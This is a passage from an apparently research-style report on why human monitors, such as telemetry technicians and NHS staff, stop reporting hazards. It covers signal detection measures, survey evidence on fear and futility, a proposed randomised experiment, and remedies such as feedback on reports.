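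Perfect scores are also a problem, because z(100%) is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses a common correction that adds 0.5 to the number of reports and 1 to the number of events. The corrected hit rate is 95.5% for a monitor who catches all of 10 planted events and 99.5% for one who catches all of 100. If both report 10% of 1,000 harmless events, their d' scores are 2.97 and 3.86, although neither missed a planted event. Researchers who compare monitors, or the same monitor over time, should therefore use similar numbers of tests.

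The formulas also assume that evidence varies as much among dangerous events as among harmless ones. Sterchi and colleagues found that this doesn't hold for X-ray images, possibly because some prohibited items are much harder to recognise than others. When officers rejected bags more readily, their d' fell, though a valid measure of sensitivity should have stayed the same. Confidence ratings from another 124 officers suggested that evidence from dangerous bags varied about twice as much as evidence from harmless ones. Sterchi and colleagues recommend also calculating a measure that allows for this:

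d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false-alarm rate)]

The ratio s is the spread of evidence from harmless events divided by the spread from dangerous ones. If s is 0.5, Ana's score falls from 2.43 to 1.79 and Ben's falls to 1.13. Under this assumption, a monitor who had only become more reluctant to report would still catch about 78 hazards while reporting 10 harmless events. Ana catches 60, so she has also lost some sensitivity. Whether reluctance alone explains her results therefore depends on the value of s in her work, which researchers would have to check, for example with private ratings.

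### Rare hazards also raise the threshold

A higher threshold may also mean, as in the vigilance experiments, that a monitor has learned how rare danger is. For someone who wants to do as little harm as possible, the best threshold is:

c = ln(R / K) / d'

R is the number of harmless events for each hazard, and K is how many times worse it is to miss a hazard than to send a false alert. In Ana's job R is 10. If K is also 10, the best threshold is 0, which is where she started. If hazards become ten times rarer, R rises to 100 and the best threshold rises to about 0.90. This change alone would account for most of the rise in Ana's threshold, even if she had lost no motivation.

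Experiments confirm that the rarity of targets has a large effect on how often people miss them. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate was four times as high when 1% of bags contained a target as when 50% did. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) review many such experiments in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* and report that changes in performance come mainly from a higher threshold for reporting a target rather than lower sensitivity.

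Several studies found that rare targets raised people's threshold for reporting them only when people learned whether their answers were correct. This held for searching for road hazards, identifying immature blood cells and matching unfamiliar faces. Without feedback, the threshold usually stayed about the same, and in some classification tasks it fell. Monitors whose recipients never reply get little feedback, so rarity may explain their silence less well than it first appears. However, experienced monitors already know that danger is rare, while people in a short experiment have to find out.

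Feedback also complicates the use of planted events to measure disengagement. In some experiments that Caruso and colleagues describe, a brief run of frequent targets with feedback made people more willing to report targets, and the effect lasted after targets became rare again. A batch of planted events could have the same effect on monitors, making them appear more engaged during the test than they were before it.

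### Questionnaires

Performance tests can show that Ana reports less readily, but not what she thinks about reporting. Questionnaires ask about that more directly. Four kinds are relevant:

| What it measures | Example | Typical statement, paraphrased | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnout | Copenhagen Burnout Inventory | I am worn out at the end of the working day | Five answers, scored from 0 to 100 |
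| Work engagement | Utrecht Work Engagement Scale | I feel full of energy at work | 0 (never) to 6 (always) |
| Helplessness | Learned Helplessness Scale | However hard I try, I have no control over the result | 20 statements, total of 20 to 80 |
| Motives for silence | Scales by Michael Knoll and Rolf van Dick | I kept quiet because nothing would change, or because I feared the consequences | A separate average for each motive |

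To validate a questionnaire, researchers check whether answers to related statements correlate, whether different scales measure different things, and whether the scores predict behaviour. For monitors, the most useful check would be whether a score predicts how many planted events someone misses or chooses not to report, because a scale could pass the other checks and still fail to identify monitors who have stopped reporting.

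The scales also overlap. A 2012 meta-analysis by Michael Cole and colleagues found such a strong relationship between burnout and work engagement that they questioned whether the two were separate. Overlap is a particular problem for helplessness. A monitor whose recipient ignores every alert would be right to agree that effort makes no difference. A questionnaire given while the recipient is still unresponsive can't show whether the monitor would stay passive with a recipient who responded.

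People may also misjudge their own effort, as the students in Hiroto and Seligman's experiments may have done. They find it even harder to report their motives accurately, because "nothing would change" is a more comfortable reason for staying silent than "I was afraid".

Even within a single scale, the choice of statement can more than double the reported rate of burnout. The NHS Staff Survey (2026), which staff of England's National Health Service answered in autumn 2025, includes seven statements from the Copenhagen inventory. Of those who responded, 43.03% often or always felt worn out at the end of a shift, 31.47% felt burnt out because of their work, and 20.05% found every working hour tiring. None of the seven statements is about whether anyone acts on what staff report.

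### What the NHS survey can show about futility

The survey measures beliefs about reporting separately. Staff say whether they would feel secure raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice, and whether they are confident that their organisation would address them. Two similar statements cover concerns of any kind. The national results come from 751,088 staff at 206 NHS trusts:

| Type of concern | Feel secure or safe raising it | Confident the organisation would address it | Gap |
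|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe clinical practice | 71.10% | 55.49% | 15.61 points |
| Anything | 60.29% | 47.59% | 12.70 points |

An earlier analysis by the National Guardian's Office treats statements about feeling safe as measures of fear, and statements about confidence as measures of futility. This reading is reasonable and suggests that doubts about the response are more widespread than doubts about safety. For any kind of concern, fewer than half of staff expect their organisation to deal with it.

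The office's final annual report calls the difference an "action gap" and describes it as widening. For unsafe practice, the gap grew from 14.74 points in 2024 to 15.61 in 2025, but it was 15.65 in 2021, so it has hardly changed over four years. The two percentages behind the gap each fell by about four points over that period, which suggests that staff feel less secure as well as less hopeful. The annual report also gives the share who feel safe raising any concern as 61.5%, rather than the survey's 60.29%, which makes the gap for that question look wider than it is.

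The gap between the share of staff who feel secure and the share who trust the organisation doesn't measure how many stay silent because reporting seems futile, or even how many feel secure but doubt the response. That second group would be 15.6% of staff if everyone who trusted the organisation also felt secure, but could be as large as 44.5% if the people without trust were mostly those who felt secure. Finding the true figure would require each person's answers to both questions. Those without trust also include staff who neither agreed nor disagreed, which is different from believing that nothing will happen.

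The survey combines all four statements into one score, which makes fear and futility harder to separate. "Strongly disagree" counts as 0 and "strongly agree" as 10, with the other answers spaced equally between them. A score of 5 could come from a nurse who feels completely safe but is sure that nobody will act, one who is terrified but sure that somebody would act, or one with no view on any of the statements. The average fell from 6.54 in 2021 to 6.37 in 2025, and a further fall could have any of several causes.

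The statements are also about how staff would feel if they had a concern, which doesn't always match what people do. The survey includes some evidence about actual reporting. Among staff who had experienced harassment, bullying or abuse, the share who said that they or a colleague had reported it rose from 48.89% in 2021 to 54.89% in 2025. For physical violence, it rose from 71.46% to 75.36%. Over the same years, confidence that the organisation would address concerns fell. Reporting an assault is different from reporting a hazard to patients, and these figures depend on what people remember. Still, they are a reason not to assume that staff who lose confidence report less.

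Staff can doubt that concerns lead to action without feeling powerless in general. In the same survey, 87.78% said their role made a difference to patients, and 54.16% felt able to make improvements in their own area of work. Many therefore believe their work matters but doubt that raising a concern will change anything. This is easier to explain as a judgement about the organisation than as general helplessness, although the survey didn't test what staff would do if the organisation became more responsive.

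Low trust can also result from fear, since someone who expects punishment from managers may expect little else from them. It can also be accurate, as an employer that never repairs its equipment should get a low score even if its staff are highly motivated and report every fault.

### What guardians think holds staff back

The people who receive concerns can also be surveyed. The National Guardian's Office's *Listening to Guardians* (2023) reports answers from 368 Freedom to Speak Up guardians, 39% of those invited. About two thirds (66% in the foreword, 67% in the main text) said that futility was a noticeable or very strong barrier to speaking up in their organisation, up from 58% in the previous survey. The figure for fear of worse treatment was 66%.

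The report concludes that futility has overtaken fear as the most common barrier. The difference is one percentage point, or about four guardians, so it is safer to treat the two as level. The guardians rated each barrier separately, and many presumably considered both strong. They were also judging other people's motives. Guardians mostly meet staff who have decided to speak up, so they may know less about those who never do.

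These figures can't show whether futility has become a bigger problem since 2023. *Nine out of ten guardians would recommend role to others* (National Guardian's Office, 2025) summarises the latest survey, which guardians answered in May and June 2025, but it concentrates on their time, pay and support and gives no figure for futility. The topics listed in the Office's *Annual guardian survey 2024 dashboard* (2025) don't include barriers to speaking up either.

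### The people who have already left

Surveys of current staff miss anyone who has resigned. According to Picker's *NHS staff report increasing pressure on staffing levels, wellbeing and engagement*, the 2025 NHS survey covered people employed by participating organisations on 1 September. A nurse who left in August because nobody acted on her reports would not appear in it. Half of those invited didn't answer, and staff who think feedback achieves nothing have a reason not to fill in a survey.

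Departures can make burnout figures hard to interpret. In 2025, 22.00% of staff in their first year at an organisation often or always felt burnt out because of their work. The share was 34.91% among those with six to ten years' service and 28.46% among those with more than 15. Burnout may be lower among the longest-serving staff because people recover as they gain experience or move to better jobs, or because the most exhausted have already left. A single survey can't distinguish these explanations.

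Resignations can change the measured rate of disengagement even when no monitor's motivation changes. Suppose 40 of 100 monitors are disengaged, and 20 of them resign before the next survey, along with 6 of the other 60. The survey will find 20 disengaged monitors among the remaining 74, so the rate will have fallen from 40% to 27%. New recruits who have yet to send an alert that is not acted on would lower it further. If the most committed monitors resign instead, the rate will rise.

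The National Guardian's Office (2025) reports that in the 2024 survey, long-serving staff had less confidence than newer colleagues. Staff departures could bias this comparison in either direction. If disillusioned people are more likely to leave, confidence declines with experience more than the comparison suggests. If they are more likely to stay, perhaps because they no longer expect anything better elsewhere, it declines less.

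Surveys of guardians can also miss those who resign. In the 2023 survey, one guardian wrote that they had been "shot down and belittled" for challenging senior leaders and now had "no fight left". If that guardian then resigned, later surveys would have recorded a successor's views instead. In the year to March 2025, 246 guardians stepped down.

Records of behaviour are less likely to miss monitors who resign, because they cover everyone until the day they leave. An organisation that keeps each monitor's results on planted events can check whether those who resigned had been missing more hazards in their final months, or reporting fewer of the ones they recognised. An exit questionnaire could add their reasons, although people who need a good reference may avoid criticising the organisation.

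## Tests that tell the explanations apart

A technician who used to send 80 alerts a month and now sends 12 might be helpless, pessimistic about the recipient, tired or afraid. Each explanation implies a different way to bring the alerts back, so researchers can tell the explanations apart by changing one thing about the job and seeing whether the number of alerts rises.

### What each explanation predicts

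A prediction in the table is firm if it follows from every version of the explanation. The other predictions depend on which version is right or on the monitor's circumstances.

| Change | Helplessness | Futility | Fatigue | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks' rest, same recipient | Little change on the original theory, recovery on the revised one | No lasting change (firm) | Recovery, perhaps brief (firm) | No lasting change (firm) |
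| Credible news that the recipient now acts | Slow recovery, because the monitor learns little from success | Alerts resume quickly (firm) | No change if energy is depleted, improvement if the effort had seemed worthless | Little change while the blame continues (firm) |
| Anonymous reporting | No change (firm) | No change (firm) | No change (firm) | More alerts, unless silence has become a habit |
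| New task, new recipient | Passivity may carry over | Normal reporting (firm) | Still tired if depleted, better if only bored | More alerts, unless the monitor expects blame there too |
| Private question about what the monitor noticed | Unclear | Noticed most hazards, unless watching has declined too | Probably missed many | Noticed most hazards, at least at first (firm) |

The helplessness explanation firmly predicts only that anonymity won't help, and the futility and fatigue explanations predict the same, so no single test can identify helplessness. The most convincing sign would be a rested monitor who has good evidence that the recipient has improved, sees a few alerts succeed, and still seldom reports hazards to that recipient or anyone else.

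Much of this uncertainty comes from the 2016 reversal of the theory. The prediction about a new task is also uncertain, because Hiroto and Seligman suggested that helplessness might be an induced "trait", whereas the later theory about people's explanations holds that it spreads only in people who blame a broad cause. The experiments tested escape, so they provide little evidence about whether a helpless monitor would keep noticing hazards.

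Futility is easier to test. In the belief-updating example, a log showing that the recipient had acted on nine of colleagues' last ten alerts would raise the monitor's estimate from 24% to 48%, well above the 25% needed to start reporting again. But the news has to be believable. If a manager who ignored the last 12 alerts promises to do better and the monitor still doesn't report, that isn't evidence against futility. In *Challenges and dynamics in reporting medical device incidents*, a hospital risk manager says that when staff see "seriousness and actions taken, they report more". Pessimistic staff would do this, but so might helpless staff after enough visible successes, so the speed of the change matters too.

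The predictions for fatigue depend on whether tiredness reflects depleted energy or a sense that the effort isn't worthwhile. Tired monitors may also have raised their reporting threshold (c) without losing sensitivity (d'). If so, asking them privately could reveal hazards they noticed but didn't report.

The most direct way to test whether monitors disengage because they fear punishment is to let them send alerts anonymously. This works only if monitors trust that they can't be identified. If just one technician is on duty at night, for example, the ward will know who sent the alert. Researchers would also have to check that recipients act on anonymous alerts as often as on signed ones. Otherwise, monitors who fear punishment might still not use the anonymous channel because it seems futile.

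### Silence from resignation and silence from fear

In management research, *Employee silence* (Pinder and Harlos, 2001) draws a similar distinction between two ways employees keep quiet about unjust treatment. In quiescence, people know that the treatment is wrong and that they could speak up, but they hold back, usually out of fear or anger. In acquiescence, they have resigned themselves to the situation and barely notice that they have alternatives.

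According to Psych Safety's *Employee Silence*, a summary of the chapter, a small outside event may prompt quiescent people to speak, whereas acquiescent people need a large and public one. Pinder and Harlos illustrate this with the 1998 wave of assault and harassment allegations in the Canadian military, when the first published accounts showed other victims that they were not an odd minority. They also think acquiescent people have to become quiescent before they speak. If that is right, a resigned monitor who starts to recover may get angry before sending any alerts, which a manager could easily mistake for a setback.

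Quiescence is close to passivity caused by punishment. Acquiescence is harder to match to a single explanation, because monitors may have judged that the recipient won't act, or they may have stopped thinking of reporting as an option, which is closer to learned helplessness. Monitors who have only judged reporting futile should change their minds after modest evidence that the recipient has started acting on alerts. Researchers could therefore separate the two explanations by varying how prominently they present that evidence. If a short note with the recipient's recent record restores reporting, futility is the better explanation. If only a public announcement works, the cause is probably closer to learned helplessness. The chapter offers a theory without data and concerns people who have suffered injustice themselves, so applying it to monitors is speculative.

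Fear can also come to look like resignation. Psych Safety's *Silenced by Fear* summarises a review's argument that repeated frightening episodes produce a habit of silence that persists without a new threat. Someone with this habit might not bother with an anonymous form, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that fear played no part in their silence.

Nurses' accounts suggest that a single experience often creates both fear and a sense of futility. In *Patterns and Potential Relationships of Organizational Silence Types Among Clinical Nurses*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) combined 19 reports of interviews and focus groups. One operating-room nurse described a leader who repeatedly rejected staff's suggestions and then criticised them in private, after which staff offered fewer. In another study, managers didn't address nurses' objections to unfair scheduling and treated those who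 objected as troublemakers. These nurses had reason to think that speaking up would achieve nothing and would hurt them.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the types of silence describe motives rather than fixed kinds of nurse. The same nurse might keep quiet about a surgeon out of fear and about the rota because complaining seems pointless. The synthesis doesn't establish that one type turns into another, because the proposed links are based on different nurses in separate studies. The order of events also varied. Some nurses lost interest in their unit after nobody acted on their concerns, while others had never been involved because they expected to leave. Fifteen of the 19 reports came from Asia, so the balance of motives may differ elsewhere.

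The synthesis cites evidence that may help separate fear from futility. In one survey, nurses' silence was more strongly associated with how safe they felt, while speaking up was more strongly associated with whether they thought they had any influence. But in other research it cites, healthcare workers' earlier experiences still affected their view of speaking up after their leaders had become more supportive. Slow recovery could therefore come from lingering fear as well as helplessness.

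Dismissal may frighten people even when no one threatens them. An emergency nurse in the synthesis began to speak less after colleagues dismissed her ideas, to avoid ridicule. Such fear also seems common in mining. Safety+Health's *Report explores workers' reasons for not reporting hazards* describes a University of Alberta survey of nearly 4,700 mining workers and contractors in Canada. The most common reason hazards went unnoticed or unreported was an inexperienced workforce (18%), followed by fear for one's career (15%) and fear of social consequences (12%). Workers worried that others would think them incompetent, that they would lose overtime, or that supervisors would move them to worse equipment.

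We can't tell from these percentages whether the frightened workers had earlier reports dismissed. Even if workers were most frightened under managers who dismiss reports, the cause would be uncertain, because those managers may also punish people who report. To find the cause, researchers would have to vary dismissal and punishment separately.

### Experiments that come close

Brief searches of PubMed and arXiv in December 2026 found no experiment that randomised whether recipients acted on alerts from people monitoring automated systems. Experiments on these monitors have usually varied how reliable the machine is. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, for instance, cites a study in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the task manually. In *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, 16 volunteers from a French aerospace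 laboratory supervised automation of varying reliability while researchers studied their mind wandering. Neither experiment tested what happens when people report a failure and nobody responds.

In the closest experiment, *Escaping the Disengagement Dilemma*, Buntaine, Nielson and Skaggs (2019) worked with the city government of Kampala, Uganda, where 2,866 residents could report on waste services by text message. Over eight weeks in 2016, the residents received 15 requests for information. In randomly chosen neighbourhoods, reporters also received messages and a phone call explaining how the city was using their reports, and the city drew up and carried out plans to fix the problems. In the other neighbourhoods, reporters got no reply, and the city didn't see their reports until the eight weeks were over.

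Residents who had joined in the previous year's round sent 79% more usable reports if the city responded, or about 0.71 extra reports each. New recruits sent only 0.16 more each, which is consistent with no effect. Buntaine and colleagues argue that a response matters more over time because people gradually learn whether the government acts. That is plausible, but the effect may not differ between the two groups. The difference calculated from the published intervals is about 0.55 reports, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.06 to 1.16.

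Five weeks after the experiment, reporters who had received a response were no more willing to volunteer for a new reporting service than those who had been ignored. This is weak evidence against helplessness, which could have made the ignored reporters less willing to try something new. It fits the explanation that reporters form a belief about one particular service. But an unanswered text about rubbish may have been too mild a disappointment to cause helplessness.

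Responding also increased the number of reports that staff had to discard by 0.19 per person. The increase in reports that were usable as sent was smaller, at 0.12 per person, and could have been zero. A monitor who trusts the recipient may send more alerts that are doubtful, so a rise in the number of alerts isn't enough to show that the monitor has recovered. The experiment combined replies, calls and repairs, so it can't show which of them mattered.

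People may also learn from how a recipient responds to other people's reports. In *Broken Cities*, Trucco (2017) randomised extra repairs of broken pavements that Buenos Aires residents had reported. Each repair led to about 20% more complaints about other problems on that block and neighbouring ones, mostly within a month. Repairs by utility companies had no such effect, so residents weren't just being reminded that things were broken.

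The new complaints came from other residents, most of whom had not complained before. Residents whose pavements the city had repaired wrote again only if the repair was faulty, perhaps because they had no other problem to report. The result suggests that seeing a colleague's alert acted on could give monitors credible evidence that alerts get a response. However, residents who complain when they choose to are very different from technicians who are paid to watch screens.

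### An experiment on monitors

An experiment that separated the explanations could work as follows:

1. Train 600 people to the same standard at watching recorded heart traces from simulated patients. Act on most of their practice alerts, so that they start out expecting a response. Record their usual sensitivity, reporting threshold and sense of duty.
2. Assign them at random to the three kinds of treatment in the table below. Within each, assign half to receive blame.
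3. Have everyone work ten two-hour shifts over two weeks, with the same traces, number of hazards, breaks and pay. After each shift, give everyone a report that shows which events were real hazards, what the recipient did, and what happened to the patients.
4. In the blamed groups, add a curt criticism to a randomly chosen quarter of the recipient's replies. In the other groups, add a neutral remark of the same length.
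5. After each shift, ask people privately what they noticed, and make it clear that the recipient won't see their answers.
6. From the eleventh shift, act on 80% of everyone's alerts and stop the blame. Before that shift, assign each person at random to a two-day rest, evidence that the recipient now acts, an anonymous channel, a new task with a new recipient, or no change.
7. Follow everyone for another ten shifts.

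| Treatment | Response to alerts | What happens to the hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Acted on | The recipient acts on 80% | The recipient's action removes them |
| Matched | The recipient never acts | Routine checks remove the same hazards that the recipient removed for a partner in the acted-on group |
| Ignored | The recipient never acts | They remain, and some patients come to harm |

People in the ignored group have no control, and they also see more patients come to harm than people in the acted-on group do. The matched group separates these two differences, because its members see the same outcomes as their partners but learn that their own alerts played no part. The matched dogs served the same purpose in the original three-group design.

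Baratta and colleagues explain why leaving out such a group can mislead researchers. A given amount of shock makes rats run less and lose some of their taste for sugar water whether or not they can escape it. Researchers who compared only rats given inescapable shock and rats given none would wrongly attribute these changes to a lack of control. Similarly, a monitor who has watched simulated patients die may be upset whether or not anyone acted on the alerts.

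The matched group could also help distinguish the original theory of helplessness from the revised one. The original theory didn't require anything unpleasant to happen. Maier and Seligman predicted that animals given food regardless of what they did would later be slow to learn how to get it. This implies that monitors whose patients always get help from someone else should become helpless too, whereas the revised theory implies that they should only if being ignored is distressing in itself. The futility explanation also implies that matched monitors will send fewer alerts, since those alerts achieve nothing, so only the recovery stage can distinguish it from the original theory.

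Experimenters have to decide at random, before each event, whether the recipient will act on an alert about it, because real recipients tend to reject the worst alerts. Suppose 90% of a skilled monitor's alerts are correct, compared with 50% of a weaker monitor's, and the recipient rejects only the false ones. The weaker monitor will get five times as many rejections per alert. If that monitor later misses more hazards, rejection will seem to have caused a difference in skill that was there from the start. A monitor who saw that only false alerts were rejected might also sensibly demand more evidence before reporting, which isn't disengagement.

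The eleventh shift is the cleanest test of the recovery changes because monitors don't see the recipient's new behaviour until the end-of-shift report. Pessimistic monitors should start reporting during that shift if they have seen the evidence and wait if they haven't. The later shifts test how well monitors learn from success. To make sure every monitor has some successes, researchers could instruct each one to send three alerts about obvious hazards, and then act on all three. Helpless monitors should change less than pessimistic ones.

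Researchers should also record whether monitors try to reach anyone other than the alert's usual recipient, because a monitor who telephones a supervisor instead hasn't fallen silent. Jones and Kelly (2014), in *Deafening silence?*, note that British inquiries into healthcare failures found staff who had raised concerns for a long time while their organisations ignored them. A questionnaire that Knoll and colleagues (2021) validated with 8,222 people in 33 countries could add evidence about motives, because it distinguishes silence caused by fear from silence caused by resignation. Eye tracking could help identify fatigue, since *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* reports different eye movements for the two states in people supervising a system.

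With 200 people in each treatment, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.28 standard deviations between the acted-on and matched groups. The recovery tests would be much less precise because each of the five changes would reach only 40 people per treatment, enough to detect a difference of about 0.63 standard deviations. Making them as precise as the main comparison would take about 3,000 people, slightly more than took part in Kampala.

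### Ethics and the length of the study

A hospital can't ignore real alerts for the sake of research. It may be acceptable to hold back reports about rubbish for eight weeks, but not reports about failing hearts. The ignored and blamed groups therefore need simulated patients, and participants should know in advance that the patients aren't real. Researchers can warn them that they may receive unfair criticism, let them stop at any time, and tell them afterwards that the criticism was random.

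Using professional monitors as participants carries an extra risk. If helplessness spreads between tasks, a nurse whose simulated alerts are ignored for two weeks might hesitate to call about a real patient the next day. Students would be safer participants but less like real monitors. It helps to start acting on alerts again at the end of the study, and researchers could check on professionals after they return to work.

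Real workplaces could randomise improvements instead. If a hospital can afford a nurse to answer every alert on only half its wards, it could choose those wards by lottery. No ward would get a worse response than before, and researchers could see whether better responses revived reporting. This design couldn't separate fear from futility as well, because a nurse who answers every alert might also be kinder to the people who send them.

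A two-week simulation is also very different from two years on a ward, because participants know it will end and their careers don't depend on it. A short experiment might detect temporary distress but miss beliefs that take months to form. It could also exaggerate the effect of being ignored, since newly trained participants lack a veteran's years of success. Following newly hired monitors for several years would help, if researchers also tracked those who resigned.

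### A monitor who is ignored, then blamed, then overworked

Maya, a hypothetical telemetry technician, encounters 100 hazards a month. For six months the ward rarely acts on her calls. A new head nurse then starts scolding her for calling. Finally, the hospital doubles the number of patients she monitors, which doubles the hazards.

| Stage | Noticed, per 100 hazards | Reported, per 100 hazards | Alerts about real hazards per month |
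|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 90 | 81 | 81 |
| Ignored | 90 | 45 | 45 |
| Blamed as well | 90 | 18 | 18 |
| Overworked as well | 60 | 12 | 24 |

In the final stage, the monitor reports a smaller share of hazards than ever, but her alerts rise from 18 to 24, so a manager who counted only alerts might think she was recovering. Asking her privately would reveal that of every 100 hazards, she misses 40 and notices another 48 but doesn't report them.

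The hospital could start by returning her to her old number of patients. If she then notices 90 hazards out of 100 again but reports only 18, the workload explains why she missed so many but not why she reports so few. The hospital could then try giving her an anonymous channel and, separately, showing her good evidence that the ward has started to respond.

Either change might fail by itself even if fear and futility are both to blame. Maya probably still reports the most serious hazards, so the interesting cases are the minor ones. With the numbers from the earlier scolding example (1 unit of effort, 4 units for a fix, and a 5-unit scolding for half of all alerts), her expected gains are as follows:

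| | Scolding continues | Scolding stops |
|---|---|---|
| Ward acts on 20% of alerts | −2.70 | −0.20 |
| Ward acts on 80% of alerts | −0.30 | +2.20 |

The alert is worthwhile only when the two remedies are combined. A manager who tried one for a month and then the other would see little change in her minor alerts, and might wrongly rule out both causes. The experiment on monitors should therefore also give some people two changes at once.

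If Maya still keeps quiet after both changes, she may have become helpless. The hospital could test this by asking her to cover a different ward that responds promptly and treats callers well. If she soon calls it as often as she used to call the first ward, general helplessness is unlikely. If she rarely calls, she may be helpless or still afraid. An anonymous channel on the new ward would help distinguish the two, although it might not help if her silence has become a habit.

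## What restores monitors' motivation

Maya will send minor alerts again only if the ward both acts on them and stops scolding her. Other remedies for disengagement have the same limitation, because each addresses only one or two causes.

| Remedy | Cause it mainly addresses | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A reply to every alert | Futility, if the monitor mistook silence for inaction | The reply proves that someone read the alert and did nothing |
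| A reasoned refusal | Futility and fear of looking foolish | The same reason will apply to every later alert |
| Visible action | Futility, and perhaps helplessness if results are quick | The monitor still expects blame |
| Power to intervene directly | Futility | The monitor fears blame for a mistaken intervention |
| A second route | Futility about the first recipient | The second recipient is silent too |
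| Protection from blame | Punishment | Nobody acts on the reports that people now dare to send |
| Fewer false alarms | Alarm fatigue | The recipient has already stopped reading |
| Rest or rotation | Mental fatigue | The monitor goes back to the same silence |

Studies of these remedies mostly measure the number of reports or response times, and few measure motivation. Most of the studies were done in hospitals, so applying their findings to people who monitor AI systems involves some guesswork.

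### Telling people what happened to their reports

At a hospital in Calgary, Canada, a physician safety leader began giving doctors personal feedback on the incidents they reported. The odds that a report came from a doctor rose to 2.4 times their earlier level, compared with 1.3 times in the rest of the city, and the increase lasted four years. Doctors still wrote only 2.65% of the reports. The comparison with other hospitals makes this fairly good evidence that the feedback helped, although the hospital was not chosen at random.

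Other projects changed several things at once. In South Australia, *Evaluation of an intervention aimed at improving voluntary incident reporting in hospitals* (2007) compared 10 hospital units that received a package of measures with 10 that didn't. The package combined better feedback with intensive education, new ways to report and changes in how managers handled reports. Reporting improved significantly, but any of these measures could have been responsible.

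*Increasing Patient Safety Event Reporting Among Pediatric Residents* describes a programme for trainee doctors that added one measure at a time over 30 months. Reports averaged 0.6 a month at first, 5.8 after extra education and 8.8 after the hospital's leaders got involved. They rose to 12.3 once trainees heard what had changed because of their reports, and to 16.6 with a financial incentive. The paper credits feedback with the most significant increase, but the monthly average rose more after the extra education (by 5.2 reports) than after feedback (by 3.5). The programme had no comparison group, and the differences between steps were not statistically significant.

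*The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* (Seferian, Berdahl and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of a more ambitious scheme at a large hospital in Los Angeles. Nurses on a unit help choose one hazard and report it for a set period. Investigators then look for its causes, and managers make changes and tell the nurses about them. In a first test on two units in 2019, reports rose from 4 to 10 a week, and the share describing near misses rose from about 6% to 47%.

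In a longer pilot on another unit, by contrast, nurses' reports about medication fell from 48 in the six months before the pilot to 41 during it, although the unit was taking on many more nurses around that time. Reports about the drug-dispensing machine, the hazard the unit had chosen, fell from 18 to 8. Nurses' attitudes to reporting barely changed.

Seferian and colleagues suspect that the nurses told the investigators about the problem in person instead. Of the 21 contributing causes identified, 17 came only from interviews with nurses. The nurses may also have seen few results for much of the pilot, because managers settled on their changes (a "quiet zone" sign and a rule to defer non-urgent phone calls) only after the investigation. A trial that randomised 20 nursing units should give a clearer answer.

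### When a reply makes things worse

Replying to monitors helps most when the people who receive their alerts are already acting on them. *Barriers to Incident Reporting by Physicians* surveyed 39 surgeons and surgical trainees, and about two thirds complained of poor feedback about changes made after reports. Yet 20 of the 24 senior surgeons believed that supervisors acted on reports, so what they lacked was news of what had changed.

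A polite acknowledgement could deepen distrust if the recipient isn't acting on alerts. A monitor who hears nothing can still suppose that someone fixed the hazard, but one who is warmly thanked and then meets the same hazard again knows that the recipient read the alert and left the hazard in place. Repeated thanks without fixes should therefore discourage a monitor more than repeated silence from a recipient who never reports back. This effect may partly explain why Finnish hospital staff disliked their software's automatic thank-you message, but no known experiment has tested it.

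If managers replied honestly, many hospital staff who report safety incidents would learn that the problem had not been fixed. *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From*, a review of England's National Health Service, cites a survey of staff who had reported incidents. Only 28% had received feedback on the action taken, 33% thought the main problem had been resolved, and 60% had seen similar incidents since. Replying to everyone would raise the first figure to 100% but leave the other two unchanged. Benn, Koutantji and Wallace (2009), in *Feedback from incident reporting*, accordingly treat action to improve safety as part of feedback, along with information.

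Visibly acting on alerts is also the most promising remedy for helplessness, provided the monitor can connect the result with the alert. Rats with a history of inescapable shock learned much better when the shock stopped as soon as they responded. If people are similar, a technician who feels helpless might learn more from seeing one patient get help within a minute than from a quarterly newsletter listing 20 repairs.

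### Refusing an alert without ending the next one

Recipients have to turn some alerts down, and how they do it seems to affect whether people speak up again. In an experiment reported by Government Executive (2019), the psychologist Danielle King and colleagues refused students' suggestions in ways that ranged from sensitive and well explained to insensitive and poorly explained. Sensitive explanations made the students more willing to make suggestions about different material when they later had the chance.

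King (2015), in *Voice Resilience*, expected the sensitivity and specificity of an explanation for a refusal to affect whether people thought speaking up was effective and safe. Qian, Hamstra and colleagues (2025), in *Disagreeing with Employees’ Constructive Disagreement*, tested specificity in two experiments. Specific reasons for a refusal made people feel safer about speaking up, which made them more willing to do it again. Giving reasons may therefore reduce people's fear of speaking up at least as much as their sense that it is futile, perhaps because the reasons show that the problem was with the suggestion and not the person.

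Monitoring differs considerably from these experiments, because a warning is more urgent than a suggested improvement and a monitor may receive dozens of refusals in a month. Over so many refusals, the content of the reasons probably matters more than their tone. Suppose a recipient turns down 12 alerts and explains that nine came from loose electrodes and three arrived when the ward was short of staff. A monitor who believes this should count three failures instead of 12, and so expect a 50% chance of action on the next real danger instead of 24%. The nine explanations might also teach the monitor to recognise a loose electrode.

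Some honest reasons for not acting on an alert, such as a lack of money for new beds, will confirm to the monitor that reporting is futile. But the monitor at least learns to raise the problem with whoever controls the budget.

### Pagers, voice badges and intermediaries

In *Communication Strategies and Timeliness of Response to Life Critical Telemetry Alarms*, Bonzheim, Gebara and colleagues (2011) compared one-way pagers with badges that let telemetry staff and nurses talk to each other. They first observed four units of a 1,061-bed hospital, then ran a randomised comparison on a 68-bed cardiac unit. The median time to first contact was 1.6 minutes with pagers and 0.5 minutes with badges. Staff closed the communication loop for 19% of clinical alarms with pagers and for all of them with badges.

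The study measured response, not motivation, but the gap between 19% and 100% could matter a great deal to a technician who takes silence for inaction. Suppose nurses act on every alert but confirm only 19%. In the belief-updating example, if a technician counts the unconfirmed alerts as failures, their estimate of the response rate would fall below the 25% needed to keep reporting after about 46 alerts. A voice badge would prevent this mistake, but it would also let an irritable nurse scold the technician immediately, which could discourage someone whose main problem is fear.

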